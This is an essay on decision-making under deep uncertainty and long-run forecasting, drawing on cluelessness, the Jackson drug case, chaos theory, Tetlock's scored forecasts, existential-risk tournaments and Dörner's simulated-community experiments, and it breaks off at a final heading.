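# Can a benevolent agent reliably choose good long-run paths under deep uncertainty?

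## What would it mean for a benevolent agent to choose well?

A benevolent agent is a person, institution or machine that sincerely aims at what is good for everyone its choices affect. Whether such aims lead to good results over decades or centuries is a problem for moral philosophy and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A gift to charity shows the difficulty. A donor can pay for insecticidal bed nets, which save a child from malaria for every few thousand dollars spent, or pay to grant wishes to critically ill children. The nets seem to do far more good. But *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which takes the example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, points out that the comparison becomes murky once later effects count. Saving lives could increase population growth, which might speed up economic development and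 technology but might also deplete resources, damage the environment or unsettle governments. Any of these effects could outweigh the life saved, and nobody has a good way to add them up.

The donor means well and may have read everything available. Can an agent like this reliably choose good long-run paths? A long-run path is the course of events over decades or longer after a choice, including which later choices remain possible.

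Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, separates three inputs to a decision: the agent's beliefs about its situation, the probabilities it assigns, and the values by which it ranks results. If we assume that the values are sound, so that the agent is not selfish, cruel or confused about what matters, any remaining failures must come from lack of knowledge or poor judgement. This assumption is generous, but it doesn't settle every question of value. Kollin and colleagues note that even someone who knows what a good life is can find it hard to estimate how good an outcome would be for the people living in it.

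### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The standard distinction between kinds of ignorance about the future comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are spread over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. A fire insurer, for example, doesn't know which houses will burn this year but knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. A manufacturer faces uncertainty when guessing the demand for a product that no one has sold before.

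Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar distinction using examples. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead were fully uncertain. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, stresses that Keynes treated measurable risk as the special case and uncertainty, which comes in degrees, as the normal condition. Keynes also noted that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they could list the advantages and disadvantages, multiply each by its probability, and add up the results.

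The modern term "deep uncertainty" covers more than missing probabilities. The DMDU Society, an association of professionals who work on decision making under deep uncertainty, applies the term where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, any of three things:

- the model that connects actions to consequences;
- the probabilities to put into that model;
- which consequences to consider, and how much each of them matters.

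The bed nets plausibly meet every part of the definition. It is unclear how child survival affects a country's population in the long run, how likely a larger population is to exhaust its resources, and how to weigh that risk against faster growth. Kollin and colleagues find no consensus on a definition, though they say that most accounts involve a severe lack of evidence, no knowledge of frequencies, and ignorance of some variables that matter. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners facing deep uncertainty ask which actions today would be consistent with their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

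A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Sepielli (2012), in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, suspects that people express credences all the time without using numbers, as when they say that Frank is probably already at the party.

Expected value is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives the example of an act that has a 50% chance of saving twenty people and a 20% chance of killing five others. Its expected value is (0.5 × 20) − (0.2 × 5), or 9 lives.

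A credal set is a set of probability functions, used in place of a single one when the evidence does not support exact numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one exact set of opinions and the whole committee represents one person's state of mind. Kollin and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for the donor's choice. Saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of depletion is 0.3 if the donor pays for wishes, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor pays for nets. The wishes then have an expected value of 6, while the expected value of the nets is between −60 and 15. Only the committee members who put the chance of depletion from nets below 0.36 favour the nets. A donor with this credal set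 is in a state of cluelessness, which means having no justified view about which of two options has the better total consequences.

### The best outcome and the best bet

"Choosing well" is ambiguous even for an agent that knows all the relevant probabilities. Sepielli describes a man, James, who reasonably believes that a pill will cure his illness when in fact it will kill him. In one sense James ought not to take the pill, because it is poison, but in another sense he ought to, because all his evidence supports taking it. In Parfit's terms, which are now common, an act is objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what it has reason to believe at the time. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, makes the same distinction for comparisons between acts. One act is objectively better than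 another if its consequences are in fact better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher on the agent's credences when it decides.

It would be natural to think that an agent should simply try to do what is objectively right and accept that it will sometimes miss. A case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, building on earlier work by Donald Regan, shows why this is a mistake. Jill, a doctor, has a patient, John, with a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve the condition without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. In Jackson's own wording, which Mason quotes, drug A is only "very likely" to bring relief. Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher, later made the partial relief certain and attached numbers, which Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective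 View” of Obligation*, sets out. With Jackson's labels for the drugs, they look like this:

| Option | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jill should prescribe A, and hardly anyone who hears the case disagrees. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug for John. If she aimed at the objectively right act, or even at the act most likely to be objectively right, she would have to risk his life.

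Parfit gives a version with higher stakes. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are equally likely to be all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B; closing another does the reverse; closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The third gate is the right one to close, even though closing it will not produce the best possible outcome. Sepielli makes the same point with a numerical example, in which one act has a 0.51 chance of a value of 100 and a 0.49 chance of a value of minus one million, while another is sure to yield 99. Nobody should choose the first act, even though it is more likely to turn out best.

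Fred Feldman rejected the moral that philosophers usually draw. Considering a case with the same structure, he held that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best, and Mason concedes that the example alone does not refute him. Mason also observes that people ordinarily give both verdicts. Once Jill learns that blood type determines which drug cures, she can sensibly say that B would have been the right one, and John can sensibly say that she was right not to risk it. Both verdicts are useful for the question of reliability. A benevolent agent cares about the actual outcome because people in the future will live with it. But as Parfit says, nobody can aim at the truth *rather than* at what they have reason to believe, because they can't tell the two apart when they choose.

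Both sides face difficulties. We can say which choice would have turned out best only if there is a fact about what would have happened had the agent chosen otherwise. Greaves assumes determinism so that such facts exist. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, regards the foundations of the objective standard as highly dubious, and sees questions about probability and about what would have happened as central to the problem.

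Smith uses a case to show that the subjective standard has a problem when probabilities are missing. Harry, also a doctor, has a patient with a tremor. If he leaves it untreated, the patient might lose the use of a foot. With one treatment the patient might lose the use of the left hand, and with another the use of the right hand. Harry can't estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that leaving the tremor alone does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor might still leave it alone, because its worst outcome is much less bad (−30 on her scale) than those of the treatments (−110 and −160). Harry would then knowingly reject the option with the highest expected value, much as Jill knowingly rejects the best drug. Smith objects to using Jill's case to argue for a single true standard of obligation, because the same reasoning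 would overturn each standard in turn as information gets scarcer. She does not conclude that everyone should always guard against the worst case. People making long-run choices are usually closer to Harry's ignorance than to Jill's fifty-fifty odds, so "best given the evidence" may itself need interpreting for those choices.

Mason requires an agent to be reasonable rather than perfectly rational, which means being good enough at estimating probabilities and recognising the relevant values. That seems about right here too, because every real agent would fail a standard that only an ideal reasoner could meet.

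### Three standards of reliability

"Reliably" can imply a weaker or stronger standard. A weak standard requires the agent to do better than it would by picking among its options at random. A usually stronger one requires it to do better than it would by doing nothing. The most demanding requires it to come close to the best attainable result.

Whether an agent does "better than chance" has to be judged by the value of the results, rather than by how often the agent picks the objectively best option. Jill never picks the best option when she prescribes A, while a doctor who tosses a coin between B and C picks it half the time and kills half of his patients. A random pick among Jill's four options has an expected value of −2.5, and drug A's is well above that. The choice of measure matters a great deal over long horizons. Greaves argues that once all effects through all time count, nobody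 can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

Most people would ask a charity or a government programme to do better than nothing. Drug A passes this test, but the gamble on B or C fails it. Doing nothing has consequences too, however, so there is no guarantee that it is a safe baseline. If Harry does nothing, his patient might lose a foot, and Greaves notes that even not moving one's hand has effects for millennia.

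What counts as the best attainable result depends largely on what the agent could have known. With full knowledge, Jill could have achieved 50, so drug A falls 10 short. On her evidence, the most she could expect was 40, so drug A does not fall short. In the mine, the cautious gate saves nine of the ten people whom perfect information would have saved. It is hardly fair to blame an agent for the gap between what its evidence allowed and what perfect foresight would have achieved. But the gap still matters to whoever bears the loss, and over a long enough period it could be most of what is at stake.

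An agent can meet one of these standards and miss another. A doctor in Jill's position who never prescribed anything would do better than chance, no better than inaction, and 40 worse than the evidence allowed. If the cabinet held only B and C, prescribing nothing would be the best choice on the evidence, so she would meet the most demanding standard without improving on inaction. A claim that an agent is reliable or hopeless is therefore not very informative unless the standard is specified.

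### Choices without a track record

Reliability ordinarily means succeeding often enough. A surgeon is reliable if enough of a thousand operations went well. Many choices about the long run can't be judged this way because, as Knight said of uncertainty in general, the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of instances to count. A society can't adopt its first constitution a thousand times and see how often things go well.

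Knight thought this made less difference to the person choosing than one might expect, because someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into something like odds and regards it as they would any other probability. But it does matter to anyone who wants to check those odds afterwards, since one good result could come from excellent judgement or from poor judgement and good luck. Knight also observed that people's confidence in their judgements is largely independent of how good those judgements are, so the agent's own confidence is little help.

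Knight saw two ways around the problem, and the limits of both. The first is to calculate a real probability for each decision, in which case uniqueness does no harm. A gambler who knows the odds can place every bet in a different game and the laws of probability still hold. But such probabilities can seldom be calculated in business, Knight's subject, and it is hard to see why they could be calculated more often over centuries. The second is to group one person's varied decisions together and treat them as a track record of that person's judgement. Some regularity does appear, because judgement is fairly stable and luck tends to cancel out, but nobody can cleanly separate the judgement from the luck. Knight also made an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life, because it makes little sense to treat such a decision as one of many.

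A related approach is to assess the agent's method of choosing rather than the single choice. Parfit does this for rules of conduct when he says that, in problems where people must coordinate, the test of a theory is how well it would do in general. To apply this test to the long run, we must decide which cases to generalise over. The gift of bed nets can be classed as a donation to a health charity, a measure that raises child survival, or an intervention in the population of a poor country. Each class has a different record, and for all of them the results that would settle the matter are centuries away.

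Many long-run choices differ from a surgeon's thousand operations in two further ways. First, they can be irreversible, removing options that the agent cannot recover later, or can recover only with great difficulty or sacrifice. Prescribing the lethal drug is irreversible, and so is prescribing nothing in Zimmerman's version of the case, because John's complaint then becomes permanently incurable.

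Unawareness means not having thought of some of the outcomes that matter, which differs from being unsure which known outcome will occur. Jill can list everything her drugs might do, but the donor of bed nets cannot list everything the donation might do. Knight allowed for events so unexpected by anyone that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

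## How far ahead can people foresee?

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, and how quickly this happens depends on what people are trying to predict. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can tell whether it will rain in a particular town three weeks from now. A benevolent agent choosing a good long-run path needs to know which features of the future it can hope to foresee, and how far ahead. Weather science has the clearest theory of this limit. There is no comparable theory for human affairs, only a handful of studies that scored people's forecasts after the outcomes were known.

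### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. The atmosphere is the standard example. Nobody can measure its state exactly, so every forecast starts with a small error, and the error keeps doubling until the forecast is useless. The time this takes is the horizon of predictability. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) relates it to three quantities: the initial error, the largest error the forecaster will accept, and the rate at which errors grow. If we express the growth rate as a doubling time, the formula is:

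horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings it takes for the initial error to reach the tolerable one. Suppose that errors double every two days and that the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the horizon is about 20 days. With instruments a thousand times more precise, the error starts at a millionth of the tolerable one and takes about ten more doublings to reach it, which extends the horizon to about 40 days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 more days. To see a whole year ahead, the forecaster would need an initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the tolerable one.

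The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than this formula implies. The formula assumes that errors double at the same pace whatever their size, but small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink, the forecast horizon has a finite limit that better measurement cannot extend. Suppose the last doubling before the forecast fails takes two days, the one before it takes one day, the one before that half a day, and so on. However small the initial error, the total can never exceed 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 days. Estimates collected in the paper put the limit for the atmosphere at 7, 10 or roughly 14 days.

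These numbers don't apply to wars or elections, which have no accepted doubling time to put into the formula. But wherever errors multiply, the logarithmic relationship still holds, so an agent that gathers far more information before acting should expect to foresee only a little further.

### Why some things stay predictable

Parts of a system can stay predictable even when its details are chaotic. In *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues studied systems with both fast and slow parts. An error in a fast part grows quickly, but it stops growing once it is as large as that part's normal range. It then no longer contributes to the exponential growth, so the fastest growth rate is a poor guide to how long the whole system stays predictable. They showed this by coupling two simple chaotic models that run at different speeds,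 and then with a toy model of atmospheric circulation. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) likewise treats the prediction horizon as something that may vary with the type and scale of the phenomenon, so the weather need not have a single horizon.

Averages can also be predictable because many independent fluctuations cancel out. Nobody can predict a single roll of a fair die, but the mean of ten thousand rolls will be very close to 3.5. Similarly, we can be confident that Chicago will be warmer next July than next January without knowing the temperature on any particular day. This works only while the conditions that determine the average stay the same. If someone swaps the die for a loaded one, the old average is no longer a reliable guide. A benevolent agent that founds an institution or transforms an economy may well change the conditions that kept past averages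 steady.

Some slow-moving quantities have been fairly predictable over decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 (it had about 6.1 billion) and a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). Two accurate forecasts are weak evidence, because it is just as easy to pick out two inaccurate ones. Open Philanthropy looked for a systematic track record but mostly failed to find one. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave numerical degrees of confidence, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. The foundation found that most of its predictions about its own grants were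 also imprecise, because the factors that mattered most to a grant were nearly impossible to state precisely.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

One study avoids many of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists for probabilities covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores them.

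The samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group were experts on nuclear proliferation. In the second group, eleven were experts on proliferation and nine on borders and secession. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly but do change. India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers within the period, and nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change.

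Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The researchers also scored two mechanical rules. One gives every change a probability of zero. The other gives every change the frequency with which such changes later occurred, which is a tough standard because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

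| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | "No change" rule | True-frequency rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
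| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the horizon on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear status. Part of this growth would occur without any loss of skill, because more countries change in 25 years than in 5. The mechanical rules also did worse at longer horizons, so comparing people with the true-frequency rule at the same horizon is more informative. At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was still only half the rule's. On borders, people's error rose from about two thirds of the rule's at 5 years to nearly 90% at 25, so they lost most of their advantage.

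Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not about borders. Over 25 years, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-experts, so they were not simply predicting change more often. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away" from the bomb, and it tested one nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that bomb engineering follows better-defined principles than the politics of secession, though they put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on this explanation.

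They acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Participants judged roughly one country a minute, on a scale with steps of 0.1 that was far too coarse for rare events, and 65% of answers were zero. They also deliberately chose favourable questions from what they call "a placid period of history". They describe the result as a proof of concept, evidence that *some* skill can survive for 25 years on *some* questions, which seems right.

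Forecasting records are also hard to interpret because history ran only once. In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts put it at 5% within ten years and non-experts at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73), and the data can't show how close that came to happening. For the whole century, the groups gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate over ten years doesn't help with the longer forecast.

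### How small risks add up

Estimates for a whole century also require some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has the same probability f in every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate how risk accumulates over time with a 1% annual chance of nuclear war. The chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. Adding the annual risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. The forecasters in the study came closer to the correct formula than to simple addition. But most of those who began with a five-year risk of 10% or more seem to have raised it too little for the longer periods, perhaps because they were anchored to their first number. A benevolent agent with this habit would neglect slow, persistent dangers.

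The formula is accurate only if the annual risk stays constant. If people halved that risk every ten years, starting from 1%, the total for the century would be about 18%. So anyone estimating a long-run risk also has to predict how well later generations will deal with it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger and more recent exercise dealt directly with threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part over four months in 2022. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters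 get right and wrong*.

Participants badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across this question and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. A general correction for optimism or pessimism about technology would not have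 fixed both mistakes.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change prediction, and it did not beat the trend.

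So far, accuracy on questions like these doesn't help us decide whom to believe about the next eighty years. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This leaves open whether good short-run forecasters are also good long-run forecasters, which nobody can check until the long-run outcomes are known. But the more accurate participants did not lean towards either side of the dispute, so an agent can't settle it by following the forecasters with the best recent records.

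Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. If so, judgement gets worse on distant questions both because the future is harder to predict and because forecasters lack the feedback that would limit this bias.

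### When the trend itself changes

Forecasts about AI can also go badly wrong in a short time. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he had put the chance of AI solving such a major problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

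Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI researchers did somewhat better and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd attributes his own early errors mainly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. In early 2025 he couldn't tell, so he often guessed halfway between the new pace and the old one. By the end of the year he had seen enough to correct this, and his later forecasts were better.

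Extending a trend is a hard forecasting method to beat, but the forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. People who expected little change did well on most of the tournament's questions and badly on the few where change was fast. An agent concerned with the long run may have more at stake in those few.

AI systems have also become good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters on the Metaculus prediction platform with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance would produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters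 on another test, although the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment disputes the parity in *Not So Fast*. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the Metaculus questions are all short-term. Nobody has yet been able to score these AI systems on five-year forecasts, let alone 25-year ones.

### Predicting what an action will cause

Predicting what the world will be like is different from predicting what a choice will change. The Manifund proposal *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* calls these "state" and "impact" forecasts, and notes that most research on forecasting has dealt with states. An impact is the difference between what happens if the agent acts and what happens if it doesn't. Someone who donates bed nets might correctly predict that child deaths in a country will fall by a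 fifth over ten years, but still not know whether the nets contributed much to the fall.

The impact of an action can be easier to predict than the future state of the world. Trials might show that nets prevent a certain share of malaria deaths, and that share could be roughly the same in good years and bad, so the donor needn't know how bad the next rainy season will be. But impacts are harder to check, because we can't observe what happens both with and without the action. Randomised trials address this by giving a treatment to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who don't get it.

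In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment that compared 15 treatments, some involving money and some purely psychological, for making people work harder at a simple task. The experts' average forecast came close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar settings made no difference to accuracy. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than students and other non-experts did. But they had no advantage in putting the treatments in the right order, which is mainly what someone consulting experts before a decision needs to know.

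*Forecasting Social Science* covers a much broader set of experiments, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which have results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects would be large and which small. If an agent overrates all its options by the same amount, it can still pick the best one. But it will go ahead with some projects that do no better than leaving things alone, and projects with hidden drawbacks may do worse.

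All of this evidence concerns outcomes that researchers chose in advance and could measure fairly soon. *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a trade-off for people who want to do good. Short-run predictions are more precise but may concern smaller effects, while long-run predictions are much more uncertain but may concern larger ones. For example, a trial of the bed nets can show how many children survive the next year or two in villages with and without nets. It can't show how the extra survivors affect the country's population, economy or politics. Running the trial for fifty years wouldn't solve this problem, because the villages without nets are in the same country and would feel those effects too.

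## Why do well-meant actions have harmful effects?

Limited foresight explains only some of the harm that well-meaning people do. Sometimes the agent could have found out what would happen but didn't, or acted despite being warned. The sociologist Robert Merton (1936), in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, named five sources of unexpected results. He added that such results can also be welcome, though a benevolent agent has more reason to worry about the unwelcome ones.

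### Merton's five sources

The most obvious cause is ignorance. Around 1930 manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because older refrigerants could catch fire or poison people and these gases did not. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Merton recognized that research takes time and energy that people need for other things, so he did not conclude that they should always do more of it before acting.

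In cases of error, the agent has the relevant facts, or could easily get them, but draws the wrong conclusion. Merton thought that people often assume, wrongly, that whatever worked before will work again. Errors can also survive because nobody checks them. For decades many doctors advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep, partly for fear that they would choke if they slept on their backs. *Infant Sleeping Position and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (Gilbert et al., 2005) concluded that a systematic review of the published studies would have shown by 1970 that sleeping on the front raised the risk of sudden infant death. Advice based on that evidence might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom alone.

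Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" means wanting an immediate result so badly that one doesn't consider later effects. The interest need not be selfish. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every sore throat as a precaution helps breed bacteria that the drugs can't kill.

Basic values can have a similar effect when people do what their values require without considering the consequences. Merton's example comes from Max Weber's account of Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and lived frugally as a religious duty. This made them rich, and their wealth eroded their frugality. Assuming that the agent has sound values doesn't rule this out, because the agent can still neglect the consequences of acting on them.

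Publicising a prediction can stop it from coming true. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Merton argued that socialists' preaching of this idea helped workers to organise and so slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

### Feedback, delay and behavioural response

Merton classified the reasons people fail to anticipate results. Three recurring mechanisms make some results hard to anticipate.

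Feedback occurs when the effects of a change influence its causes. A thermostat produces stabilising feedback because it switches off the heating when the room gets warm. A bank run involves reinforcing feedback because each withdrawal gives other savers a reason to withdraw. An agent who ignores feedback may expect steady improvement and instead get a reversal or runaway change.

Delay makes feedback harder to manage. *Bathtub Dynamics* (Booth Sweeney and Sterman, 2000) describes a factory that keeps 50,000 units in its warehouse and sells 10,000 a week. Orders suddenly rise to 11,000 a week, but production takes four weeks to respond, so the warehouse loses 1,000 units a week and ends up with 46,000. Raising production to 11,000 only stops the loss. To refill the warehouse, the factory has to make more than it sells, for instance 12,000 a week for four weeks, and then cut back to 11,000.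 A manager who forgets the delay will see no response to the first increase, order another, and eventually have far too much stock.

Behavioural response means that people adapt to a policy in ways that can undo it. In 1989 Mexico City banned most drivers from using their cars on one weekday a week, depending on the last digit of the number plate. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2008) found no evidence that the air improved. The number of cars went up, and the evidence suggests that people bought additional, often more polluting, vehicles so that they could drive every day.

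### Simulated communities

In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began to study how people cope with such systems by putting them in charge of simulated ones. He explained in a 1983 lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, that politicians don't like psychologists watching them work. He turned instead to ordinary citizens, since those who write to the newspapers are often sure that they could do better than politicians.

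*Komplexes Problemlösen* (Funke, 1986) reviews the early experiments. In the first, twelve students with an average IQ of 122 advised Tanaland, a fictional African region of farmers and herders that a computer simulated with about 50 linked variables. Their task was to improve the inhabitants' living conditions. The region was stable at the start, but nearly every student destabilized it, often with catastrophic results. The students became very involved and took more and more measures as things got worse.

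*Sim City* (2022), a blog post about Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*, describes a simulation in which players had six planning sessions over ten simulated years and could cancel or change their earlier decisions. One player improved medical care and the food supply. Births and life expectancy rose at first, but the population then grew exponentially while the food supply grew only linearly, which caused a famine.

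A policy's delayed harm is easy to miss. Suppose that a region adopts a policy when it has 500 people and food for 1,000. Each year after that, the food supply grows by enough for another 50 people, while the population grows by 7%. After ten years there are about 980 people and food for 1,500. The surplus is slightly larger than at the start, so evaluators would judge the policy a success. In the twenty-first year there isn't enough food.

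In Dörner's best-known experiment, 48 people each played alone as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town with a municipal watch factory, for ten simulated years. The simulation had more than 2,000 variables. His team then compared the twelve most successful players with the twelve least successful.

The better mayors worked out what a vague aim such as "a more pleasant town" meant in practice and kept to a fairly consistent set of priorities. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions than the others. They also stayed with a topic for longer, backed up each main decision with several supporting ones, and stopped from time to time to examine their own thinking. The poor mayors tended to drop one problem as soon as a more conspicuous one came up, or to spend too much time on details.

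Dörner also saw failure change how players treated the simulated people. Across his games, some unsuccessful players responded to falling production by threatening to execute workers for sabotage. One turned a village into a forced-labour camp. Another, on hearing of a famine, said the inhabitants would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Nobody was really starving, and players might behave better if people were. Still, these players had set out to help, and it's worrying how easily one of them used future generations as an excuse.

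It's less clear what the experiments measured. Dörner found that intelligence tests did not predict success. Funke points out, however, that the score for success may have been unreliable and that the players' intelligence was above average. Dörner and his colleague Franz Reither anticipated the complaint that anyone would fail at running a system they didn't understand, and replied that politicians are often in the same position. Funke doubts that the simulations were realistic enough to support this comparison.

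Experience and concern helped somewhat. Reither compared twelve aid workers who had spent six to eight years in Africa or Asia with twelve who had not yet started. The experienced workers were better at thinking of causes as networks rather than chains, but they tended to act whatever the circumstances, and even they could not stabilise the population. In a simulated epidemic, students who faced a dangerous disease worked more persistently and got better results than students who faced flu. This suggests that caring about the outcome improves decisions but does not replace understanding the system.

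Practice helped too. Funke describes a simpler game in which twenty mathematics students each made twenty attempts to land a spacecraft on the moon and learned to handle its non-linear behaviour. Someone choosing a long-run path for a society has fewer chances to learn through practice.

### Bathtubs

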